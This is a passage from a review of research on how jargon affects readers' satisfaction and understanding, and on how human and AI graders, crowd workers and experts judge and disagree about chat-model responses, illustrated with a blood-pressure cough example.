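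According to Cruz and Lombrozo, laypeople can spot the gap in a circular explanation when it is worded plainly, but when it contains a technical term, they assume the term fills the gap, though they couldn't say how. For instance, someone who reads that candles change "base excision repair" may assume that this change links candles to cancer.

In a fourth experiment to test this, 1,014 people also judged how many gaps each explanation had. Added jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by 0.80 points and had no detectable effect on satisfaction with complete ones. It made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, which statistically accounted for a little over half of the rise in satisfaction. Jargon also made the writer seem more expert, but it did so for both circular and complete explanations, so this can't by itself explain why only the circular ones became more satisfying.

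To rule out the possibility that some participants understood the jargon and learned from it, Cruz and Lombrozo replaced real terms with invented ones, such as "dryholysis" for "hydrolysis". The invented jargon still made circular explanations more satisfying, and this time the perceived gaps accounted for the whole effect. The same happened when the explanations appeared as social media posts and each person saw either jargon or plain text, though the effect was only about 0.3 points, less than half that in the fourth experiment. The smaller figure is probably a better guide to everyday reading, because participants in the earlier experiments rated how "jargony" each text was before rating how satisfying it was, which may have drawn their attention to the jargon.

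Two further experiments weakened the effect but didn't remove it. In one, participants tried to answer a follow-up question that only a complete explanation would have prepared them for, and then rated the explanation again. The advantage of jargon in circular explanations fell from about 0.95 points to 0.55. In the other, people tried to explain the phenomenon themselves, and the advantage fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5. In the experiment with follow-up questions, jargon also gave complete explanations a small advantage of 0.13 points, so the effect wasn't limited to circular ones.

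Participants also expected others to rate their explanations more highly after reading a text with jargon than after reading a plain one. But among participants who wrote good explanations, only 22% of the explanations written after a text with jargon contained any jargon. When new participants rated these explanations in the last experiment, those without jargon scored about the same as explanations by people who had read plain text, while those that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher. Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that jargon would make people overestimate their explanations, but on average people expected lower ratings than they received, whichever text they had read.

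### Why earlier studies of jargon disagreed

Psychologists had found in many studies that jargon makes explanations more satisfying, while researchers in science communication had found that it makes them less comprehensible. Cruz and Lombrozo argue that the two groups had run different experiments. The psychologists had mostly added jargon to poor explanations and asked about satisfaction, while the communication researchers had mostly replaced plain words with jargon in fairly complete explanations and asked about comprehensibility. When Cruz and Lombrozo varied the quality of the explanation, the way jargon was introduced and the question readers were asked, they reproduced both results.

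This reconciliation is convincing for short scientific explanations, because the opposite findings came from the same materials and the same kind of participants. But it rests on only three to five topics, and Cruz and Lombrozo expect different results from more sceptical readers, who might doubt that the jargon is relevant.

Participants who read jargon were also more inclined to seek an expert's advice before deciding whether an explanation was true. It is less clear whether this effect is good or bad. Cruz and Lombrozo listed it among the harms in a 2024 conference abstract, *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality*. In the 2025 article they call it arguably beneficial, because laypeople usually can't check a scientific explanation themselves. The later view seems right for a patient who is thinking of stopping a blood-pressure pill.

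In the cough example, the results favour Response B. Response A gives a real mechanism, so it resembles the minimal or complete explanations, which were less satisfying when jargon replaced plain words. A patient could think that A's author knows more medicine and still find A the worse answer. Jargon is more likely to help a vague response. "Your pill affects the bradykinin pathway, which causes the cough" explains very little, but it may satisfy a patient more than "Your pill causes changes in the body that lead to coughing".

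Side-by-side comparison might reduce the advantage that jargon gives a vague response. In the first four experiments, participants read about a different phenomenon each time, so nobody saw both a plain and a technical version of the same explanation. Readers might notice what a vague response leaves out more easily when a good plain explanation is next to it, much as people did after trying to answer a follow-up question. If both responses are vague, readers have no better explanation to compare them with and may prefer the one with more jargon.

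### Repeated exposure to the same style

Readers also change as they use a model. A patient who asks about blood pressure every week gradually learns what an ACE inhibitor is, and the term stops being jargon. Familiarity may have the opposite effect with stylistic habits, since a phrase that seems lively in one response can become irritating after several hundred.

In July 2026, an OpenAI employee who goes by roon argued that readers tire of chat models' mannerisms after seeing them again and again, and can therefore come to dislike a model's writing even if it stays the same. The reply was that the prose itself had got worse.

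Heavy users may object to newer responses because they have read so much model writing, because the prose got worse, or both. If exposure is the cause, people who have never used a model should enjoy its writing about as much as its first users did. If the prose got worse, newcomers should also prefer the older model's responses. A developer could test this by showing the same pairs of old and new responses to newcomers and heavy users, and checking whether only the heavy users object to the new ones.

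Clark and colleagues' count of unusual wording in recent models gives the reply some support, because it doesn't depend on how much anyone has read. But most of the older models in their study were small ones from other developers, so the count doesn't show that any particular company's prose declined. The two explanations also overlap, since readers tire sooner of a habit that appears more often.

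Single comparisons are a poor way to detect this kind of fatigue. Suppose a model uses a certain phrase in one response out of five. A voter who judges three pairs, with one response from that model in each, will probably see the phrase once or not at all. A programmer who reads 100 of the model's responses a day will see it about 20 times. Collecting more votes from people who have seen only a few responses doesn't help. The developer would need votes from people who have used the model for weeks.

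### Letting readers set the level

Since readers differ, and the same reader changes over time, a chat service could offer several versions of each response and let the reader choose. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, tried this with 16 people, most of them students or researchers in science and engineering. Each person named two technical topics that interested them but they knew little about. They explored one topic in an ordinary chat and the other in a chat with a slider on each response, for up to 15 minutes each. GPT-5 mini wrote versions for the slider's five positions, aimed at readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher.

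Thirteen of the 16 participants valued the slider, and 13 said the ordinary chat was inconsistent, with too much information or jargon in some responses and too little in others. Seven had typed the level they wanted into the ordinary chat, including four who hadn't yet seen the slider. When people moved the slider down, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted a shorter response.

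Panigrahi and August don't report which levels people settled on, so the study can't show whether a doctoral student, for example, wanted a harder text than an undergraduate did. It does show that people with technical training wanted control over jargon when they read outside their own field. The study had few participants, mostly from universities, so it provides little evidence about patients or the general public.

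The slider's levels also didn't always differ as labelled. Ten participants wanted the levels to be more distinct, and six said that the two lowest levels felt much the same, as did the two highest. Panigrahi and August then had several models write five versions of an answer to each of 98 scientific questions, and measured jargon as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar ones. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, increased the jargon at every step for 46% of the questions, while GPT-5.1 did so for only 5%. GPT-5.1's answers almost always got longer from one level to the next, but the share of unfamiliar words rose between the postdoctoral and senior researcher versions for only 28% of the questions.

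## What graders are asked: overall preference, single criteria and tests of understanding

The same grader can reach a different verdict when asked a different question. The table shows how the patient and a physician might answer five questions about the cough example.

| Question | Patient | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is better? | Probably B | A, if reading for their own purposes |
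| Which is clearer? | B | Either, since both are easy for them |
| Which has less unexplained jargon? | B | B if they imagine a patient, otherwise a tie |
| Which would suit a patient who has never heard of bradykinin? | B | B |
| What could the patient do about the cough? (asked after reading one response) | Can answer after B, probably not after A | Can answer after either |

The jargon question doesn't specify a reader, so two physicians who agree completely about both responses could still answer it differently if only one of them is thinking of a patient.

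### Which response is better?

Graders can answer a question about overall preference with one click, and they can weigh everything they care about, including qualities the researchers didn't think to list. But the researchers can't tell from the answer how graders weighed each quality.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tried to estimate how much each of ten kinds of error lowers a response's overall score. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly by four models of the time. One group of crowd workers scored the responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked the errors, which included factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request.

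Refusals lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting information the user had supplied) lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of responses, so this is weak evidence of how much people mind them. The researchers left "ease of understanding" off their list because they thought it too subjective, so they could not estimate how much clarity affected the score.

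In their second experiment, which is more relevant to jargon, they gave the models hidden instructions to sound more or less assertive, or to use simpler or more complex language, including technical terms. Across 1,500 responses, the overall score correlated with how assertive a response seemed (0.68) and how complex it seemed (0.53).

The instructions changed more than the wording, so the results don't by themselves show that people reward jargon. Models told to sound unsure refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% normally, and graders have good reason to dislike refusals. When the researchers carefully checked a sample of responses themselves, they also found fewer factual errors in the more complex ones, so some of the preference for complex responses may have been deserved.

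More worryingly, crowd workers missed more factual errors and inconsistencies in assertive responses than in cautious ones, even after the researchers set refusals aside. The workers were answering a direct question about errors, so asking about accuracy separately doesn't remove the influence of tone.

Later experiments by Cruz and Lombrozo complicate the result for complexity. Laypeople were less satisfied with a real explanation when jargon replaced its plain words. These experiments are a better guide to the cough example because they changed the wording but kept the explanation's quality about the same, and because participants were reading to learn why something happens. A crowd worker, by contrast, can score a product description without needing to understand or use it.

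The finding that an overall preference can hide serious faults has better support. In the study by Elhassan and colleagues, clinicians often chose a response they had rated no more harmless than the one they rejected.

### Which response is clearer?

A developer can ask readers about clarity directly. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers compare an original summary of a scientific paper with a version simplified by GPT-4o mini. They judge understanding, naturalness and simplicity separately, and can say that there is no difference. They also mark the sentences they find difficult and the words they find complex. In the cough example, the developer could learn what was wrong with Response A from a patient who highlighted "kininase II" and "airway afferents", but not from a vote for Response B alone.

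Graders can give quite different answers to separate questions about the same texts. For *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve paragraphs from language technology papers, using prompts that researchers use for their own drafts. Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 pairs of original and edited paragraphs, with two people judging each pair. For each of four qualities, they read two statements and said which paragraph fitted each statement better, and whether slightly or strongly. The scale runs from −2, a strong preference for the edited version, to 2, a strong preference for the original, with 0 meaning no preference.

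The average was −0.44 for clarity, −0.25 for excitement, −0.12 for authenticity and −0.08 for trustworthiness, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Even the average for clarity was less than halfway from no preference to a slight one, and graders still preferred the original in a substantial share of pairs. That average may also overstate the usual effect of editing, because Miletić and Falk selected pairs that differed a lot, and some of their prompts asked for clearer or more readable text.

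Miletić and Falk interviewed five of the graders afterwards. All five had found the task hard and said that most of the questions, except those about clarity, were too subjective to answer with confidence. This is some evidence that ease of understanding isn't too subjective to ask about, but graders can answer a question easily and still be wrong. One of the statements about clarity, "I read this text smoothly and fluently", is about how easy the reading felt. The graders were also specialists reading about their own field, so their answers can't show whether an outsider would have followed either version.

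Graders also find it hard to judge one quality without being influenced by others. Hosking and colleagues included some responses that the same model had written to a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant, but no more likely than the others to contain factual errors or contradict themselves. The crowd workers still marked them down for both. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first, which then affects their answers to specific questions. A patient who dislikes Response A for its brusque tone, for example, might also call it less clear.

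### What specific questions gain and lose

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, compared overall preferences with judgements on single criteria. They hired five experts, four in computer science and one in mathematics, to judge long AI-written research reports answering computer science questions. In the simpler task, an expert read three reports and ranked them by personal preference. In the longer task, the expert judged each report on four criteria before ranking all three. The criteria were relevance (whether each passage addressed the question), coverage (whether the report included what the expert expected), and two measures of how well the citations supported the claims. An AI grader scored the reports on the same four criteria.

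The experts agreed with the AI grader much more often when both judged the same criterion. On questions in or near the experts' fields, the AI grader's coverage scores matched the experts' overall preferences for 25.0% of pairs and their coverage judgements for 58.3%. Each pair could end in a win for either report or a tie, so 25% is no better than guessing. For relevance, agreement rose from 31.7% to 43.3%. It didn't improve for one of the two citation measures (53.3% and 50.0%), perhaps because the experts and the AI grader had chosen different claims to check.

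Much of the mismatch arose because the experts had been thinking about things besides coverage when they ranked the reports. A developer who saw only the 25% might miss this and conclude that the AI grader was bad at judging coverage. The experts also had different priorities. One expert's rankings followed their own judgements of relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims.

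The drawback of this consistency is that graders can't report a problem that no question covers. None of the four criteria concerned clarity. Hwang and colleagues separately asked the experts about organisation and flow, and found signs that these also affected the rankings, by amounts that varied between experts.

A question about clarity or jargon has the opposite gap, because it doesn't measure whether a response answers what was asked. Suppose a third response to the patient reads: "Some blood-pressure pills can make you cough." It has no unexplained jargon and is easier to read than Response B, so it could win on both criteria. But the patient asked why the pill causes a cough, and this response doesn't explain that. A developer who trained a model only on answers to the jargon question could get many responses like this one.

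Specific questions also take longer. The experts needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, and 90 minutes when they judged the four criteria as well. At their average pay of $31 an hour, the extra time raises the cost of one three-way comparison from about $25 to about $47. Chat responses are much shorter, but the extra questions would still add time.

### How close the grader is to the subject

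Hwang and colleagues also varied how well the experts knew the subject. Four of the five experts first judged reports on existing questions in or near their own fields. All five then wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately, often from their own research, and judged the reports on those.

The AI grader's total score matched the experts' overall preferences for 65.0% of pairs on the existing questions and 57.3% on the experts' own questions. Agreement on relevance, however, was higher on the experts' own questions (54.7%) than on the existing ones (43.3%). When the researchers showed the experts cases where the AI grader had disagreed with them about relevance, the experts were more likely to defer to it on the existing questions, and more likely to call the difference a matter of opinion on their own questions.

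Hwang and colleagues conclude that AI graders resemble a general researcher more than a deep specialist. This is plausible, but the two sets of reports answered different questions, one of the AI systems had changed in between, and there were only 60 and 75 pairs. The researchers also discarded questions outside an expert's field, so the study can't show how experts judge unfamiliar material, which is what the patient reading Response A has to do.

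### How the format affects the result

The format of the task may change the ranking even when the criterion is the same. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had 20 people judge eight texts by four language models for honesty and comprehensibility. Five compared the texts in pairs, five rated each text, five picked the best and worst of four texts, and five said whether each text met a criterion.

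GPT-4 came first overall by every method, and Mistral 7B did badly throughout, but the order in between changed with the method. Luminous Base finished ahead of Llama 2 in the pairwise comparisons and behind it when people picked the best and worst. For comprehensibility, the best-and-worst results also did not correlate strongly with those from the other methods. This is weak evidence, because each method had five people and the differences could easily come from the people rather than the method.

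The difference in time is more convincing. Comparing all 28 pairs of texts took 61 minutes on average, while rating each text once took 26. Three of the five people who did the pairwise comparisons called them tedious or exhausting, and some participants began to skim. Someone who skims may miss whether a term is defined. A leaderboard voter who judges a single pair doesn't have this problem.

### Which response would suit this reader?

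When the grader isn't the intended reader, a developer can describe the reader in the question. *Mind the Gap*, for example, prompts an AI grader to judge as an on-call engineer. For the cough pair, the developer might ask which response would suit "a patient".

That description is vague, since a patient could be a retired nurse. "Someone who left school at 16, started the pill last month and has never heard of bradykinin" is more useful, because graders can tell from it whether the reader needs Response B's explanation. Response B never names the alternative drug, though, and graders could still disagree about whether this reader would want the name to take to a pharmacist.

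Graders who are asked to judge for a described reader still have to imagine what that reader would understand, and the curse of knowledge tends to make them overestimate it. Their judgements apply only to that reader, so a developer with millions of users would have to write several descriptions and decide how much each should count.

Actual readers don't have to imagine another reader when they judge a text, but they may still make the same error. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 American adults without medical training, each of whom read six plain-language summaries of medical reviews. Experts wrote three of them. For the other three, the participant first asked a chatbot questions about the research, and a language model then wrote a summary based on that conversation. Participants rated each summary from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including how well it matched their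 own level of knowledge, and answered questions about its content.

With the personalised summaries, the average rating for matching the reader's knowledge rose from 4.13 to 4.42, and the average comprehension score rose from 9.03 to 9.83 points. Part of the comprehension gain may come from practice, because everyone read the expert-written summaries first. However, people who gave higher ratings did not score noticeably higher on comprehension. All the correlations between ratings and scores were within 0.08 of zero. With only 50 participants, a true correlation of about 0.3 is still possible, but even then a reader's rating would be a poor guide to whether that reader had understood.

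### What did the reader understand?

A test of understanding replaces the grader's opinion with answers that someone can mark. To test the cough pair, a researcher would randomly give each patient one of the two responses and then ask what is causing the cough, what they could do about it, and whether they should stop taking the pill in the meantime. Each patient can read only one response, rather than both side by side, because someone who had read B could use it to answer questions about A.

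A test of understanding can show that both responses failed, which a preference for B would not reveal. Neither A nor B tells the patient whether to stop the pill. If a third of patients in each group wrongly thought they should stop it at once, the developer would learn that both responses need another sentence.

Ratings and tests can give different results. *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) used 50 biomedical abstracts, each with one plain-language summary written by a person and six written by GPT-4 following different instructions. The researchers recruited 150 people without medical training through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. These readers rated summaries from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including simplicity and coherence, and answered three multiple-choice questions about each study's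 motivation, methods and results. The questions were the same for every summary of a given abstract.

In 1,346 complete responses, readers rated the GPT-4 and human-written summaries similarly. Across six versions and five qualities, the only significant difference was that readers thought the GPT-4 summaries written to be informative gave less of the necessary background. But readers answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries. The amount they could recall in their own words did not differ significantly.

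The human-written summaries were easier to understand, but all six GPT-4 versions had easier scores on three readability formulas, including Flesch–Kincaid. The GPT-4 summaries written specifically to be simple received the lowest ratings for simplicity. Guo and colleagues don't know what made the human-written summaries easier to understand, but those summaries were shorter on average, which could be part of the reason.

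When a reader rated a summary one standard deviation higher for simplicity, their accuracy was about 4 percentage points higher. This relationship was too weak for the average ratings to show which kind of summary people had understood better. Data quality is also a concern because only 34% of the responses passed the researchers' checks on attention and time spent, although careless answers would normally hide a difference between the summaries rather than create one.

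### When ratings and tests agree

In other studies, ratings and comprehension rose together. Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, randomly gave 576 people at a German hospital either an original medical document or a version simplified by ChatGPT. The five documents included a scan report and a discharge summary. Readers rated the simplified versions higher in every category and answered 82.2% of questions correctly after reading them, compared with 62.2% for the originals. The pathology report was the only one without a statistically significant rise in correct answers (from 51.3% to 61.2%), though readers rated its simplified version higher too.

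A larger study at Google found a smaller gain. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, tested 4,563 people on 31 texts from six areas, including law, finance and medicine. Simplifying the texts raised the share of correct answers from 44.3% to 48.2%. On scales from −2 to 2, readers' confidence in their answers rose by 0.24 and their reported ease by 0.33. Accuracy improved most for medical research articles, by 14.6 percentage points. In most other areas the gain was modest, but readers still tended to feel more confident. The researchers concluded that a rise in confidence is a poor substitute for measuring comprehension.

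The most likely explanation for the different results is that the texts differed more in one study than in the other. Stephan and colleagues compared documents that physicians had written for other physicians with versions for patients. Readers easily noticed the difference, and it affected what they understood. Guo and colleagues compared summaries all meant for the public, so the differences were harder to notice. The cough pair resembles the texts in Stephan and colleagues' German study, so a patient's preference for Response B is probably a good sign that B is easier to understand. When two leading chat models both answer in plain language, the comparison is more like the one by Guo and colleagues, and the preferred response may not be the one people understand better.

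This is an inference from a few studies of health information and other expert texts. Participants in those studies rated texts rather than choosing between two, so a direct comparison could give different results.

### What a good test requires

Questions intended to test understanding can instead measure how well readers think they understood. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* describes a survey in which 99 people each read three hospital discharge summaries. After each one, they answered eight questions intended to test factual recall and two about how clear the summary seemed. But the factual questions included "Do you know your diagnosis?" A reader can sincerely answer yes and be wrong, so this question doesn't test understanding unless readers also have to state the diagnosis.

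Guidroz and colleagues ran three pilot studies before the final study. They found that long texts turned the task into a search for the right sentence, and that many participants wrote free-text answers too short to mark. People who already knew the subject could answer without relying on the text. The final study therefore used short texts with two multiple-choice questions each, and excluded people with a background in the subject. At least two researchers reviewed every question.

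Readers also need time. Participants in Chan and colleagues' study spent an average of 88 minutes on six summaries and were paid $8 an hour, or about $12 per person. In the German study, 82% of participants completed the ratings but only 76% completed the comprehension questions. People who drop out may well be those who understood least, which would make a text look clearer than it is.

The number of readers needed depends on the size of the difference. Suppose each reader answers one question, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a gap as large as the one in the German study would take about 75 readers per response, while the average gap in the Google study would take about 2,560. A developer can't do this for every pair of responses, but could test readers on a small sample of pairs and check how often they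 better understand the response that graders prefer.

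## How far crowd workers, experts and the public disagree

Developers rarely test what readers have understood, so they mostly rely on graders' judgements, and graders often disagree. Some of this disagreement comes from careless grading, and some from differences in what people know and want. Collecting more votes will average out the carelessness, but it won't resolve disagreement between people who want different responses, such as a physician and a patient.

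### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Suppose two graders judge 100 pairs like the cough example, each with one plain response and one full of jargon, and agree on 70 of them. That sounds good, but two people flipping coins would agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

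If graders agree on 70% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means the graders always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

Chance agreement depends on how often each grader picks each kind of response. If both graders pick the plain response 80% of the time, they will agree by chance on 68% of pairs (64% where both pick the plain one and 4% where both pick the other). Raw agreement of 70% would then give a kappa of only 0.06. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports raw agreement of 78% among a group of AI graders but a kappa of 0.39, using a version of the measure for more than two graders.

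Graders can also rate most items positively and still disagree about which are better. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, clinicians rated the clarity of a model's answers, and 79% of the ratings were positive. But the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when graders give the same item similar scores and near 0 when they don't, was −0.18. One likely reason is that most answers were about equally clear, so the differences in scores came mainly from the clinicians. In a side-by-side comparison, these clinicians might often have preferred different answers.

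### Careless grading and stable differences

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from inattention, mistakes or unclear instructions, and "signal" when it comes from graders' own beliefs and experience. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds that the text or the task can cause disagreement, such as when a question has two meanings, and that each cause can produce random or systematic variation.

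If a physician picks Response A and a patient picks Response B, their votes don't show whether the disagreement is stable. The developer could show both people the same pair again a few weeks later, with left and right swapped. If each picks the same response again, the difference is probably stable, but if either switches, that person's first vote may have been close to a guess.

Having several graders from each group judge the same pair also helps. One physician and one patient could disagree for many reasons, but if nine out of ten physicians pick A and nine out of ten patients pick B, the groups almost certainly differ. The developer must record who gave each verdict. If the file holds only the majority verdict, this pair appears as a tie, and nobody can spot a grader who always picks the response on the left.

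Few public datasets allow all of these checks. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked for datasets in which two grader pools had judged the same items, and rejected two of the four candidates. One had only one participant per conversation, and the other published combined scores without identifying the graders. Leaderboards have a similar problem because most voters contribute little. Scale AI reports that about 60% of Showdown's users had taken part in three or fewer comparisons.

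Few studies ask the same person to score an item twice. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, asked experts to rescore some business proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. A one-point shift is small, but it could reverse a close comparison, and a developer who saw only the later scores might mistake the change for a disagreement between two experts.

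### How often jargon divides graders

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined why graders disagree in two datasets. In MultiPref, four graders compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five graders scored each response, and the researchers derived preferences from the scores. After setting aside pairs on which every preference was slight, they found that graders disagreed about the winner on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

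The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and labelled the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in a response accounted for 14% and 24%. "Complexity", meaning how much expertise a response assumes, accounted for 10% in both. In one such pair, a user asked for an explanation of "Schrödinger's cat", a term they had overheard. One response referred to "the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics", while the other described the absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics.

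This is the closest research on large preference datasets has come to measuring how often graders disagree because of jargon. It implies that jargon played a part in about 4% of all MultiPref pairs (10% of 39%), but the true figure could be higher. Explaining a term takes extra words, so a dispute over Response B in the cough example might count as a dispute about length. The estimate is also based on ten or fewer examples from each dataset, and the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text without asking the graders.

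Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not mistakes. This is plausible, since reasonable people could disagree about most of the disputed pairs. But carelessness could also have caused some of these disagreements, and the researchers had no repeat verdicts to show whether graders would make the same choices again.

### Experts and crowd workers judging the same pairs

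In MultiPref, two ordinary crowd workers and two experts who had passed a screening graded each pair of responses. MultiPref's creators assumed that graders within each group didn't vary. Jha tested this on 10,461 comparisons of responses from six models and found that the two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time.

When two experts disagree, there is no majority, so the result depends on how the analyst resolves the disagreement. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where both experts agreed and both crowd workers agreed. The experts and the crowd workers gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. They picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, and on the other 14.4%, one group picked a winner and the other called a tie.

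A second dataset, MT-Bench, gave similar results. Its creators and the experts they recruited had judged some of the same responses. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and picked opposite winners on 8.5%.

Jha considers 9.2% a minimum for MultiPref, because pairs on which both pools are unanimous are probably easier to judge. Across all pairs, the share with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how Jha broke ties. The pools disagreed about as often when the two models differed greatly in strength as when they were closely matched, so the disagreement didn't come only from nearly equal pairs.

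However, these figures don't show that expertise caused the disagreement. Suppose that for every pair of responses, each grader, expert or not, has a 65% chance of giving the most popular label, a 25% chance of giving the next and a 10% chance of giving the third. Two graders would then disagree 50.5% of the time. If two experts agreed on a label and two crowd workers also agreed on one, the two labels would still differ 25.5% of the time. Both figures are close to Jha's, even though expertise makes no difference in this example.

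A better test would compare how often one expert disagrees with one crowd worker and how often two experts disagree. Jha reports only the second figure. The study does show that one expert's verdict on a single pair of responses is a poor guide to another's.

### Why a longer ranking would probably change

Despite this disagreement, in both datasets the six models ranked in the same order whichever pool's labels Jha used. Over thousands of comparisons, disagreements that favour a model largely cancel out those that count against it.

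The order might still have changed if the models had been closer together. In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, so the gap between two models also changed, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The two models separated by 0.8 points had a 38% chance of swapping places, but did not. When Jha repeatedly drew new samples from the comparisons, at least one model changed place in 28% of the samples.

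If more models share the same range of win rates, the gaps shrink and there are more neighbours that could swap. Suppose each neighbouring pair has a chance q of swapping, independently of the others. The chance of at least one swap among K models is then:

1 − (1 − q)^(K − 1)

The table shows Jha's estimates for models spread evenly over the range, along with the value of q that each gap implies.

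| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps (q) | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 99.97% |

Public leaderboards often list dozens of models, many with similar scores, so changing the grader pool would almost certainly reorder some of them. Many of these changes would be minor, such as 14th and 15th place swapping, and a leaderboard that reports margins of error might already show those two models as tied. A developer can therefore probably use either pool to tell a strong model from a weak one. Choosing between two similar versions of the same model is riskier, because the result could depend on who does the grading.

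Jha also doesn't report how much the win rates would change with a different group of experts, so some of the difference between pools may be due to chance.

### Three AI graders agreed more with the crowd

Jha then gave 2,500 MultiPref comparisons to each of three AI graders: two Qwen3.6 models and Google's Gemma 4. Each grader judged every pair in both orders, to allow for position bias. On the pairs where a grader gave the same verdict both times, all three matched the crowd workers more often than the experts. The larger Qwen model matched the crowd workers on 53.8% of pairs and the experts on 46.9%, a gap of 6.9 percentage points. The gaps for the other two graders were 5.2 and 3.7 points.

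When Jha included the pairs on which a grader had contradicted itself, the lead fell to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and for two of the three graders it was no longer clearly different from zero. The direction was the same every time, but the effect is modest, and other AI graders might not show it.

When a developer reports how often an AI grader agrees with humans, the figure therefore depends partly on which humans the developer hired. Jha doesn't know why the AI graders were closer to the crowd. One possibility is that their developers trained them on crowd workers' preferences, but Jha couldn't check this without information about their training data. Jha had earlier suggested that random errors in the labels were responsible. If so, more consistent AI graders would have leaned further towards the crowd, but they leaned less, so Jha withdrew the explanation.

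### Disagreement among experts

Experts with similar jobs might agree more than MultiPref's did. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 American professors who taught contract law from the same casebook. The professors compared short answers to 40 questions typical of first-year students. Some answers came from other professors in the study, and the rest from Gemini 2.5 Pro or NotebookLM, a Google tool that could consult the casebook. In each of 2,918 comparisons, a professor chose the answer they would rather give a student, and ties were not allowed. When choosing between an AI answer and a colleague's, the professors chose the AI answer about 75% of the time.

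When two professors judged the same pair of answers, one by Gemini and one by a colleague, they agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, about 68% on questions about particular cases or statutes, and about 65% on legal doctrine and hypothetical cases.

Salinas and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared professional standard, because agreement was higher than a minimum they calculated from the share of votes each answer received. This test is too easy to pass, because agreement can never fall below that minimum and will often exceed it even if everyone guesses. For example, if two of four professors choose each answer, the minimum is zero, but two of the six possible pairs still agree.

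The agreement looks much weaker after correcting for chance. The professors chose Gemini's answer over a colleague's 76% of the time, so two professors who shared only this tendency would agree on 63% of pairs. On that basis, kappa is about 0.37 for policy questions, 0.12 for cases and statutes, and 0.04 for the other two kinds. These figures are rough because they use the same 76% for every professor and kind of question. They suggest that the professors agreed that Gemini's answers were usually better, but often disagreed about when a colleague's answer was better. The professors did share some standards, since they were more likely to choose a colleague's answer if that colleague's answers had done well with the other judges.

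The professors were instructed to consider clarity, accuracy and usefulness for teaching, but they gave only one overall verdict. The researchers measured clarity themselves with the Flesch reading-ease score, another readability formula. After they allowed for length and other features, an answer that scored one standard deviation easier to read had about 23% lower odds of winning.

This result doesn't mean the professors disliked clear answers, because the formula penalises long legal terms that students have to learn. It may also be weak evidence about students, who didn't judge any of the answers.

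Experts may also find it hard to explain their own verdicts. Lin and colleagues tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, predict the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. They edited the model using a few of an expert's scores and a description of the expert's background. When they added the criteria the expert claimed to use, the predictions became less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. The experts may not follow their stated criteria, or the editing method, which researchers developed mainly for changing facts in a model, may not be able to use those criteria.

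Miletić and Falk noticed a similar mismatch between graders' stated views and their choices. The graders they interviewed were generally negative about AI writing, although graders in the study had on average preferred the paragraphs that GPT-3.5 had edited. A developer who asks experts how much they mind jargon may therefore get answers that don't predict how they vote.

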